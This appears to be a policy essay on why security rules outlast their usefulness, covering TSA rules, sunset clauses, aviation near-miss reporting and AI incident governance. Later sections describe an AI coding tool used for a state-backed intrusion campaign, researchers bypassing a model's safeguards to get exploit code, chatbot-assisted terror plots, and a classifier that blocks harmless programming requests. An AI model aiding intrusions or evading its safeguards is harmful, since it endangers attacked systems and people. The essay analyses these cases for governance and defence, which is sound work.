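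Suppose one shoe bombing would damage an official's standing 100 times as much as ending the shoe rule would improve it, so B is 100 and S is 1. Suppose also that the official expects to serve four years and that the chance of a successful shoe bombing would be 1% a year. Then q is about 0.04 and q × B is 4, which is greater than S, so the official keeps the rule.

Society should keep the rule only while p × L × r > C. On the illustrative figures used earlier for shoes, a yearly attack chance of 1% makes the rule worth $5 million a year (0.01 × $5 billion × 0.1), but it costs passengers $250 million, 50 times as much. The official still has a reason to keep the rule unless the yearly chance falls below about 0.25%, or one attack in 400 years, whereas society should drop it once the chance falls to 50%.

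The two tests differ so much partly because the official's leaves out r. After a bombing, few people would ask whether the old rule would have caught the bomber, so the official would be blamed even for the nine bombs in ten that the rule would have missed. The official's test also leaves out the passengers' lost time, because no single passenger would be very grateful to save 20 seconds.

Nobody has measured B or S, and officials care about more than their standing, so the inequality cannot predict a particular decision, but it does suggest when removal becomes possible. New equipment can lower q, or at least give the official an answer to critics. Another body can share the blame, as Congress did when it allowed the TSA to stop enforcing the lighter ban. S can also grow. When Kristi Noem ended the shoe rule, Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025) reported that faster screening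 would help with the crowds expected for the World Cup and the 2028 Olympics.

Officials can also be blamed for removing a rule even if no attack follows. CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy* reported that Senator Tammy Duckworth called Noem's decision "reckless" in April 2026, nine months after passengers were allowed to keep their shoes on, though nobody had tried to bomb an aircraft with a shoe in the meantime.

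### The 2013 plan to allow small knives

The knife ban followed a disaster rather than a foiled attempt. The Federal Aviation Administration imposed it straight after the attacks of September 2001, in which the hijackers used small blades (Fortune (2026)). On 5 March 2013 John Pistole, then head of the TSA, announced that from 25 April passengers could carry folding knives with blades of up to 6 centimetres. The plan also allowed hockey sticks, billiard cues, small souvenir bats and up to two golf clubs, but kept the ban on box cutters and razor blades.

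Pistole made a good case at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *TSA's Efforts to Advance Risk-Based Security* (2013). A team of TSA experts had reviewed the list of banned items over two years. Cockpit doors were now reinforced, and intelligence indicated that non-metallic bombs were the main threat. Covert tests showed that looking for harmless items distracted screeners from bomb parts. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, had permitted such knives since August 2010. Since then, more than 5 billion passengers outside the United States had been free to carry them, and the TSA knew of no incident. When the TSA allowed small scissors and screwdrivers in 2005, critics predicted a wave of assaults, but government auditors later found none.

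The time saved would have been modest. Screeners were finding about 2,000 small knives a day and spending two to three minutes on each, according to NDTV, which adds up to 67 to 100 hours of work a day across the country. About 1.8 million passengers flew each day, so roughly one in 900 lost a knife.

A coalition of unions representing 90,000 flight attendants campaigned against the plan and began a legal challenge. The major airlines' association also opposed it, and 145 members of the House signed a letter asking Pistole to keep the ban. Three days before the change was due, he postponed it to hear from an advisory committee (MPR News' *Feds delay policy to allow small knives on planes* (2013)). He abandoned the plan on 5 June, as the House was debating his agency's budget. A few hours later the House still approved an amendment to block it, by a voice vote without dissent, according to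 HeraldNet's *TSA drops plan to allow small knives on planes*.

Pistole said he had found no "across-the-board support" for allowing pocket knives on planes. The Los Angeles Times' *TSA to continue prohibiting carry-on pocket knives on planes* reported that union representatives thought he had yielded to particular members of Congress. Both accounts can be true. Representative Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the TSA had not consulted the people affected (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Thompson Statement on TSA Announcement Keeping Knives Prohibited Onboard Planes* (2013)). Consultation changed some minds. Debra Burlingame, for example, whose brother piloted the plane that hit the Pentagon, opposed the plan until TSA officials explained their reasoning to her.

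The flight attendants had a reasonable objection. Pistole was concerned with whether a penknife could bring down an aircraft, a risk the cockpit door had largely removed. The flight attendants work outside the cockpit and worried that a drunk or violent passenger could stab them. A rule written to stop hijackers had become a workplace safety rule. That made q much larger, because any stabbing in a cabin would have counted against Pistole. The worldwide record suggested that the danger was still small, though that record depended on airlines reporting incidents.

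### Other forces that keep rules in place

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that American government grows in a crisis and then shrinks, but not to its former size, an effect he called a ratchet. Wars and depressions leave behind agencies and interest groups, and people become used to powers they would once have resisted. The airport liquids rules fit this pattern. The near-total ban of August 2006 gave way within weeks to a limit that is still in force 20 years later. The June 2026 order on AI models also left commitments behind, since Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity to the government and to help develop standards for future models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. But the pattern has exceptions. The shoe rule ended for nearly everyone, and ordinary lighters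 are allowed in cabin bags again.

A rule can also create people who gain from it. At airports, the clearest example is the TSA itself, which sells exemptions. PreCheck members pay about $78 for five years, and they could keep their shoes on for most of the time the shoe rule was in force. This gave frequent travellers, who had the strongest reason to complain about the rule, a cheap way to avoid it. More recent relaxations have also gone to PreCheck members first. *TSA revives pre-9/11 tradition with gate access for certain travelers without tickets* (Mion, 2026) reported that members could bring guests without tickets to the gate at 13 airports, a practice the government had ended in 2001. There is a security reason to start with members, since the TSA has already vetted them, but charging for exemptions also gives the agency less reason to end a rule for everyone.

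A rule can be harder to remove when other countries have copied it. Dozens of countries adopted the liquid limit, and Crabbe said that coordinating changes between the TSA and the UN aviation agency takes years. The lighter ban was easier to drop because no other country had one. Matching foreign practice is not always enough to get a rule changed, though, and the knife plan failed despite it. A copied rule may also outlive the original. Agents abroad kept asking the bag questions for 14 years after the TSA dropped them, then switched to other questions. *Travel Tip* (2016) describes its writer being asked in London where he worked and what he did.

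Statutes in the table do not consistently outlast agency measures, even though only a legislature can repeal them. The statute on lighters lasted 28 months, while three agency measures lasted 16 years or more. An agency can end its own order at any time, but its officials alone face the blame for doing so. Statutes can also be hard to narrow. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, quotes the law professor Neal Katyal on a "ratchet-and-lock scheme" in American security law, in which a president reads a vague statute broadly, the courts defer, and the president then vetoes any attempt to narrow it, so Congress needs a two-thirds majority to override the veto. Legal form matters more when opponents sue, as the EPA found when a court suspended its memorandum.

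### Costs on the public and costs on firms

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a large stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each lose a little. If he is right, rules that burden the public should outlast rules that burden firms. The cases in the table give this some support. Passengers put up with the bag questions, the shoe rule and the liquid limit for 16 years or more. Water suppliers were free of the EPA memorandum after seven months, and Anthropic, which spent much of June 2026 meeting officials in Washington, was free of its order after 18 days.

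There are several counterexamples. The select-agent rules have lasted 29 years, although they apply to universities and laboratories, which can organise. The advance-data scheme for air freight has only become more demanding since 2010. Most companies in the chemical-plant programme came to support it, partly because they valued its staff vetting. Firms may accept a rule that they helped to shape or have already paid to comply with.

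The lighter ban is an exception in the other direction, because it fell mostly on the public and ended quickly. Zippo, a lighter maker with a large stake in the ban, had given the TSA information in support of lifting it, according to SecurityInfoWatch. An organised group wanted the knife ban to stay. In both cases, who bore the burden seems to have mattered less than whether an organised group wanted the rule to end or stay, but nine rules, chosen because people remember them, are not enough to establish this.

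### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause is meant to solve this problem by making a power lapse unless legislators renew it, so the government has to justify keeping it. Lauenroth's main example is Section 702, an American surveillance power. After the public learned that FBI staff had misused it, Congress extended it for only four months in December 2023, then renewed it in April 2024, hours after it had expired. Lauenroth thinks the fight over renewal shows the clause working as intended, though a sceptic would point out that the power survived.

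Legislatures usually renew expiring security laws routinely. In March 2006, Congress renewed the expiring parts of the Patriot Act, the main American security law after September 2001 (EFF). A later Congress extended three of them again (Lungren, *A Congressional Perspective on the PATRIOT Act Extenders*). The British Parliament has given renewals even less scrutiny. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* (2018) reports that only four members of the House of Lords, including the minister, spoke in the 2003 debate on renewing indefinite detention for foreign terrorism suspects. In 2006, thirteen MPs attended the first renewal debate on control orders, which restricted suspects' movements. Ten years later, the House of Commons extended the successor powers without debate (PSA Parliaments, *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws*, 2016).

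Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argued that sunset clauses do little good and also do harm, because legislators with doubts about a harsh law vote for it as a temporary measure, and it then becomes permanent through renewal. Lauenroth replied that this mistakes a correlation for a cause. An Australian case supports at least Berman's claim about why legislators vote for such laws. AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) says that special powers for the country's domestic intelligence agency won support from both main parties only because they would expire after three years.

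The blame inequality helps explain the routine renewals. A sunset clause changes who must act, but a legislator who votes against renewal still looks like the person who removed the protection. Renewal is seriously contested when new information has made the rule itself embarrassing. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* says an expiry date forced Congress to settle the dispute over the mass collection of Americans' phone records, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. In Canada, two special terrorism powers lapsed in 2007, and a speaker quoted by openparliament.ca noted that terrorism prosecutions had continued without them. Parliament restored the powers in April 2013, less than two weeks after the Boston Marathon bombing.

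These cases mostly concern surveillance and detention, which affect few people and operate in secret. Checkpoint rules affect millions of voters, who might pay more attention to a renewal vote. Congress has never put an expiry date on the shoe or liquid rules, so there is no direct evidence of how such a vote would go.

### When removal ends a useful rule

An expiry date can end a good rule as well as a bad one. The chemical-plant programme lapsed even though nearly the whole House had voted to keep it.

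Ending the shoe rule may also have been a mistake, or at least a decision made for the wrong reason. Noem said that better technology had made the rule unnecessary. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that investigators for the department's inspector general then tried to get simulated weapons and explosives past checkpoints, and questioned whether the machines could detect enough in shoes to support the new policy. The department let only 13 people see a key finding, none of them in the leadership of the TSA, which had to fix the problem. By March 2026 the inspector general had still received no formal response. The report remains classified, and outsiders know it only through letters and press accounts.

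If the scanners cannot see into shoes, the rule was stopping more than its critics assumed. But on the earlier figures, even a rule that stopped half of the shoe bombers who would otherwise succeed would be worth its cost only if there were one such attack every ten years. So removing the rule could have been right even if the official reason was wrong. Jeff Price, the aviation security expert, told Fox 32 Chicago that random screening should continue. Checking the shoes of one passenger in 20 would cost a twentieth as much as checking everyone's, and it might deter more than a twentieth as many bombers, because they could not know who would be picked.

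## Near-miss reporting and independent investigation

Officials ended the shoe rule before anyone had resolved a secret finding that bore directly on it. After an accident, by contrast, investigators establish and publish what failed before regulators choose a measure. Rules made this way are more likely to be well aimed, as the two responses to TWA Flight 800 suggest. President Clinton's measures against bombs came within days of the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, took four years to identify fuel vapour as the probable cause. The FAA addressed that cause in 2008, 12 years after the crash, when it ordered changes to make the vapour in fuel tanks less likely to ignite.

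### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

Aviation also collects reports of close calls, because an investigation comes too late for the people who died. The American reporting system grew out of a crash that a warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain.

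The United pilots had reported their escape. According to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), their airline had recently set up an anonymous reporting programme, which warned other United pilots and notified the FAA. But there was no established system for warning pilots at other airlines.

In 1975 the FAA announced a national programme and asked NASA, the space agency, to run it. Pilots had reason to trust NASA because it could not punish them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and works as follows:

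1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes an incident to NASA.
2. An analyst, often a retired pilot or controller, removes anything that could identify the reporter.
3. If the report points to a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can fix it.
4. NASA publishes selected reports in a database and a newsletter.

The FAA cannot use a report to penalise the person who sent it. That person can also avoid a penalty if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. For this, according to NASA, they must have reported within ten days, broken the rule inadvertently and had no violation in the previous five years. The FAA (2021) says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

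NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total at more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. The "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which drew on the reports, forbids crews to chat or do inessential tasks during critical parts of a flight. It costs almost nothing, and distraction can contribute to many kinds of accident. The rule was also a response to the 1974 crash of an airliner at Charlotte, whose pilots had talked about politics and used cars during the approach. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

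Other industries have found ASRS hard to copy. NASA runs a version for railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined when government auditors checked in 2022. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) examined reporting in nine American industries and attributed the success of ASRS partly to its early work with the aviation industry. They also found that reporting systems rarely work for both learning from mistakes and punishing them, because people who fear a fine stop reporting.

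### Investigation without blame

The same principle governs accident investigation worldwide. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) notes that countries must also investigate serious near misses.

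In the United States, litigants cannot use the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages, which gives airlines and manufacturers less reason to withhold information. The NTSB also cannot make rules, so it has no rules of its own to defend. After the Detroit bombing attempt of 2009, by contrast, the agencies that had mishandled the warnings also helped choose the response.

### Close encounters near Reagan airport

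Collecting reports does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided beside Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac River that passed close to one runway's approach.

KBIA (2025) reported six weeks later that the NTSB had counted 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. That figure includes every pass within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, which may be unremarkable where helicopters fly beside runways. But in 85 of those encounters, about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

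Pilots and controllers had also reported close calls. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) put these at more than 18 a year and found that 49% of helicopters on Route 4 had exceeded its altitude limits at least once.

In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) gave Congress the board's explanation of why nobody had used this evidence. The FAA had never defined how close was too close. Its software flagged 874 events in the area between June 2022 and May 2025, but the staff who reviewed them classed none as a near midair collision. They were mainly checking whether anyone had broken a rule. A dangerously close pass could be within the rules, because controllers routinely allowed helicopter crews to keep clear of airliners by sight.

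The people who needed the data often didn't have it. The Army did not take part in the industry's data-sharing programme, and its local brigade had filed no near-collision reports. The airline could not see the radar-based records. Helicopter operators were mostly unaware that their aircraft were setting off collision warnings in airliners, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

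The FAA had more data than anyone, so lack of access does not excuse it. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or closing the nearby section of Route 4. FAA managers did not adopt the proposal, and members of the group did not recall hearing why. The agency also refused to mark danger areas as "hotspots" on pilots' charts, partly because it used that word for ground movements. In March 2025, six weeks after the collision, the NTSB urgently recommended closing that section whenever aircraft were using the runway concerned, which suggests that the controllers' proposal more than a decade earlier had been well aimed.

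The NTSB thought that frequent safe outcomes had led controllers and crews to accept a growing gap between the rules and what they did. This resembles the psychological experiments in which participants were reassured by near misses. Fear also played a part, as some FAA staff would speak to investigators only if they had retired or were about to.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* (2026) contains 50 recommendations, including an agreed definition of a close encounter, a public database of close encounters, and prompt notice to everyone involved in one. The NTSB cannot compel the FAA to accept them, and it listed the FAA's failure to carry out earlier recommendations among the factors that contributed to the crash. But the Department of Transportation must answer the NTSB in writing within 90 days, whereas the controllers'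 group had no right to a reply.

### Boards for chemical plants and computer networks

Congress authorised the Chemical Safety Board in 1990, and it began work in 1998. It investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations that it cannot enforce, though some have informed federal regulations, according to The Spokesman-Review. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026) reported that President Trump's administrations had proposed eliminating the board in five budgets and Congress had refused each time. Congress gave it $14 million through 30 September 2026, but the next budget again proposed eliminating its funding (CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027*). The American Chemistry Council, a trade association for companies the board investigates, lobbied to keep it and called its reports a valuable resource, according to Bloomberg Government's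 *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*.

The Cyber Safety Review Board had less protection. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 under a presidential order, with members from government and industry. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, but it completed reviews of the Log4Shell software flaw, the Lapsus$ hacking group and a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service, as Gizmodo recounted. The Microsoft review concluded that the company could have prevented the intrusion.

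In January 2025 the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including this board, citing misuse of resources. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the board had just begun to investigate how hackers linked to China had broken into nine American telecommunications companies. A dismissed member told Axios (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025) that the board had taken a few years to settle how it should investigate. A former member expected that any replacements would have to start again.

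Both boards could embarrass powerful companies, but a memo was enough to stop one, while only Congress could abolish the other, the chemical board. That legal difference probably mattered, though the chemical board also had 27 years of work and the support of an industry.

### What AI companies must report

In November 2025, Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions with incident-reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act the following month. The table compares the EU, California and New York. It draws on *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, except for New York's deadline and recipient, which come from the governor's announcement.

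| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | "Serious incident" | "Critical safety incident" | Same definition as California |
| Does it cover events without harm? | Generally no | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | As California |
| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
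| Recipient | National regulators | California Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

The EU definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the European Commission's AI Office. The code of practice for that duty gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model.

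California's definition has four parts. Three require harm:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury

Under the fourth part, a company must report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

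None of these definitions clearly covers a foiled misuse attempt. Suppose that a model gave someone effective help with a chemical weapon and that police arrested them before they could use it. Because nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive its developer, the company would not have to report this in California or New York, or under the EU's definition of a serious incident. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered events such as unauthorised use of a model, if they gave evidence of an increased risk of mass casualties or damage of $1 billion. The final version replaced this with California's wording.

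### Proposals, and a test on ten incidents

A stronger case for covering near misses is that companies often have evidence of the danger while others have evidence of the harm. A developer may know that its model gave dangerous advice but not what the user did with it, while the police may find a weapon without knowing that a model helped. Gomez and colleagues conclude that reporting should be compulsory because developers hold the evidence and have the least incentive to share it. Press reports are a poor substitute. According to Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), the AI Incident Database overrepresents attention-grabbing incidents because it depends on journalism.

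Ortega proposed that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a model, setting out their evidence that it does not pose an unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakened a claim in that case. For example, if a company had claimed that its model could not help a non-specialist find and exploit software flaws, a non-specialist using it to do so would count as an incident even if nobody was harmed. The company would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could examine the model, find the cause and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. This resembles aviation, where one airline's near miss leads to a warning for all airlines. But companies would write the claims themselves, so they would have a reason to claim as little as possible unless the agency could reject a vague case.

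Gomez and colleagues developed a scheme for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and tested it on ten incidents. The scheme has eight questions, answered in order, beginning with whether AI was a cause and ending with whether a near miss revealed a weakness that could affect other systems or countries. Some events, such as a model helping with a chemical or biological weapon, go straight to international escalation even if no harm has occurred.

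The scheme escalated five incidents, including a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used an AI coding tool. It issued alerts for two others, one of which was an exposed database that researchers had found. It discarded the remaining three, including an alleged ricin plot that Indian police had disrupted. Nobody had confirmed that AI played any part in that plot, so it was ruled out at the first question, before the one about near misses. If someone had confirmed AI's role, the plot might have been escalated directly, but the evidence would probably have been in a company's records.

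Discarding an incident here means only that it needs no international response, and with so little evidence, discarding the ricin case may have been right. The test was also small, and the team that designed the scheme chose the incidents and judged the answers without an independent list of which incidents deserved escalation.

Any scheme that covers near misses also needs a reporting threshold. AI companies refuse so many suspicious requests that a duty to report every refusal would make the serious ones hard to find, much as 15,214 encounters near Reagan airport were harder to act on than the worst 85. Monitoring software will also miss some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents.

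A voluntary system probably would not fill the gap. Wei and Heim note that AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and that the industry has almost no unions like those that help run some aviation reporting programmes.

### Attacks and accidents

A fair objection is that all this experience comes from accidents, since aviation's no-blame systems leave out deliberate attacks, including foiled ones. ASRS excludes crimes such as hijackings and bomb threats, and NASA passes any such report to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. The NTSB must give up the lead in a crash investigation if the attorney general decides that a crime may have caused the crash.

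Prosecution is the easier part of the objection to answer, because an inquiry examines the defences rather than the attacker's guilt. The Senate Intelligence Committee published its findings on the Detroit attempt in May 2010, some 17 months before the bomber pleaded guilty. The TSA had already committed itself to body scanners by then, which illustrates the drawback of acting before an inquiry is finished.

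Secrecy is harder to deal with. Publishing an account of a pilot's error helps other pilots, but publishing a successful jailbreak helps attackers as well as defenders. Wei and Heim add that software companies can often patch a security flaw, while a weakness in an AI model may be harder to remove, so details could stay dangerous for longer. Attackers also adapt to what they read, unlike aviation hazards such as terrain.

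These are good reasons to limit who receives the details, but not to do without reports. NASA sends its alerts to whoever can fix the hazard, and an AI regulator could likewise warn other developers without publishing the method. Too much secrecy also causes problems. The FBI's doubts about the Oldsmar attack were not public for nearly two years, and the TSA's leadership could not read the finding about the agency's shoe scanners.

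The ASRS distinction between inadvertent and deliberate violations would also suit AI companies. A developer that promptly reported a safeguard's failure could be protected from penalties based on that report. It would remain liable if it had known about the weakness and ignored it, and the user who exploited the weakness would get no protection.

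## AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 and the government response

The public knows mainly about the AI incidents that a company, the police or an auditor chose to disclose. Between November 2025 and November 2026, such disclosures led to letters, hearings, a voluntary accord and one binding order, which responded to a demonstration by researchers. None of the foiled attacks that became public in that period led to a binding rule.

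### The spying campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported what it believed was the first large cyberattack in which AI did most of the work. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic said the group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few of them, although Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* put the number infiltrated at 30, including technology firms and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. Claude sometimes invented results, such as login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its output.

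Anthropic noticed the activity in September 2025, closed the accounts, and told the affected organisations and the authorities. Only Anthropic could see how the group had used its model, and some security researchers complained that it had published too few technical details for anyone else to check its account.

Closing the accounts did not burden ordinary users, and the same measure works against other kinds of intrusion attempted with Claude. But it does not act on a chokepoint, because the group could switch to another company's model or download a free one and run it on its own computers. In hindsight, it did only moderately well, since Anthropic acted after some of the intrusions had succeeded. Nobody has published covert tests of how reliably the company spots such users.

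The House Homeland Security Committee called Anthropic to testify that December, but no binding rule followed. The victims were anonymous and the suspects were out of reach. A binding rule would probably have needed a new law, as with shop sales of bomb ingredients.

### Plots that involved a chatbot

The eleven or more plots that ICCT counted, about one every two months, come closer to the usual idea of AI misuse. ICCT looked for cases in which generative AI played a part in the operation, and excluded the use of AI to make propaganda. It analyzed twelve violent plots and compared them with experts' predictions about malicious uses of AI.

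The count is a minimum because it depends on police finding the conversations and mentioning them. In the Montreal case, police have kept the details secret. The count is also weak evidence of how much AI helped. As more people use chatbots for everyday questions, more plotters will too, and a plotter who would once have used a search engine counts the same as one who could not have managed without AI.

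Small Wars Journal (2025) described a separate database of plots and attacks from 2025 in which people used AI to learn about subjects such as avoiding detection and making explosives, to create images of the planned attack, and to refine their tactics in conversation. Police said a soldier who blew up a rented truck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the answers contained information that was already public.

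The best evidence that AI has made attackers more capable comes from Nigeria. ICCT cites Cambridge University research based on interviews with Boko Haram militants, who described using chatbots to make their bombs more powerful and improve their tactics, and said they "use it a lot". The militants belonged to an established armed group with experience of explosives, and they may have exaggerated. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) expected AI to have a gradual effect, making propaganda, recruitment and planning easier while also improving the tools for catching terrorists.

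Governments have mostly responded to these plots with arrests. In November 2025, the U.S. House passed a bill by Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, for a yearly assessment of the threat from terrorists who use generative AI, but it then sat in a Senate committee without a vote. On 17 March 2026, Pfluger asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to study how terrorists and other malicious actors use AI, writing that the challenges were "not well understood" (quoted in Nextgov, *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI*, 2026). GAO accepted the request but had to wait for staff to finish other work, according to MeriTalk.

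A yearly assessment would not have stopped any of the plots, so it fails the hindsight test. It would be cheap, though, and could help Congress choose a better measure later. Since 2001, arrests at the planning stage in the United States have almost never led to a rule, and the lack of anything stronger fits that pattern.

### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking.

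Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, then found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws despite the safeguards. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, shared the finding with the government, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

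On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

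The government's letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials explained themselves mainly through the press. Bracy summarises a Politico account of tense calls between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and officials who included the commerce and treasury secretaries. The officials thought Amazon's findings were proof enough, and one called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The Next Web, citing anonymous sources, reported that officials may also have feared that a China-linked group would gain access to Mythos through the weakness.

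Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws, all already known. It later found that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The company argued that no developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

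Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the order. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some people saw a political motive for the order. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms the Pentagon wanted, and in March the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Others blamed Anthropic for promoting Mythos as too dangerous to release widely. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, wrote that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product as a munition.

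### What the order achieved

The order does badly on most of the five tests. The weakness was in a safeguard, but the order restricted access by nationality, and an American could have used the same technique. The order stopped the technique on Fable only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones and had to shut out both. It did not cover other companies' models that could do the same work, so it fails the variants and chokepoint tests.

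The cost test shows what officials needed to find out. These inputs are illustrative. Suppose that a million people each lost $10 worth of useful work a day while Fable was offline. Over 18 days, C is $180 million. Suppose that a serious cyberattack costs $5 billion, and that the shutdown would have stopped only 1% of otherwise successful attacks, because attackers had other models to use. Then:

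p* = $180 million / ($5 billion × 0.01) = 3.6

The shutdown would have been worth its cost only if three or four such attacks would otherwise have succeeded within those 18 days. But if the bypass had unlocked abilities that only Mythos had, the shutdown might have stopped half of the attacks. In that case the break-even value p* falls to 0.072, or about a 7% chance of one attack in 18 days, and a cautious official could reasonably have supported the order.

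The best defence of the government is that, three days after the launch, officials had evidence of a hole in the safeguards but could not yet know how large it was. The model behind those safeguards was one that Anthropic itself would not release to the public. The British and American governments were in a similar position in August 2006, when they banned most liquids overnight. But testers could have settled the main question quickly by trying the same requests on other models. The government made that harder by not explaining its concern in its letter to Anthropic.

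In Britain, a member of parliament complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting, and a French presidential candidate called the order a wake-up call. The European Commission had proposed measures to reduce its dependence on foreign technology earlier that month, so the order strengthened an existing policy. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in American use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality.

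### What remained after 30 June

The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic said testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

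The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks one, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. By Anthropic's account, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration code, and the blocked behaviour was routine defensive work. So the classifier targets a detail of the last incident but removes little risk. It is a company safeguard, not a law, but Anthropic built it under government pressure. Anthropic said it would keep refining the classifier to reduce its mistakes.

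The promises that Anthropic made to the government are better aimed. They go further than the conditions that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced:

- Government testers get early access to any model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to its safeguards.
- Anthropic tells officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and shows them its threat reports before publication.
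- Anthropic provides staff and computing power for joint research.
- Anthropic works with the government and other companies on a shared voluntary standard.

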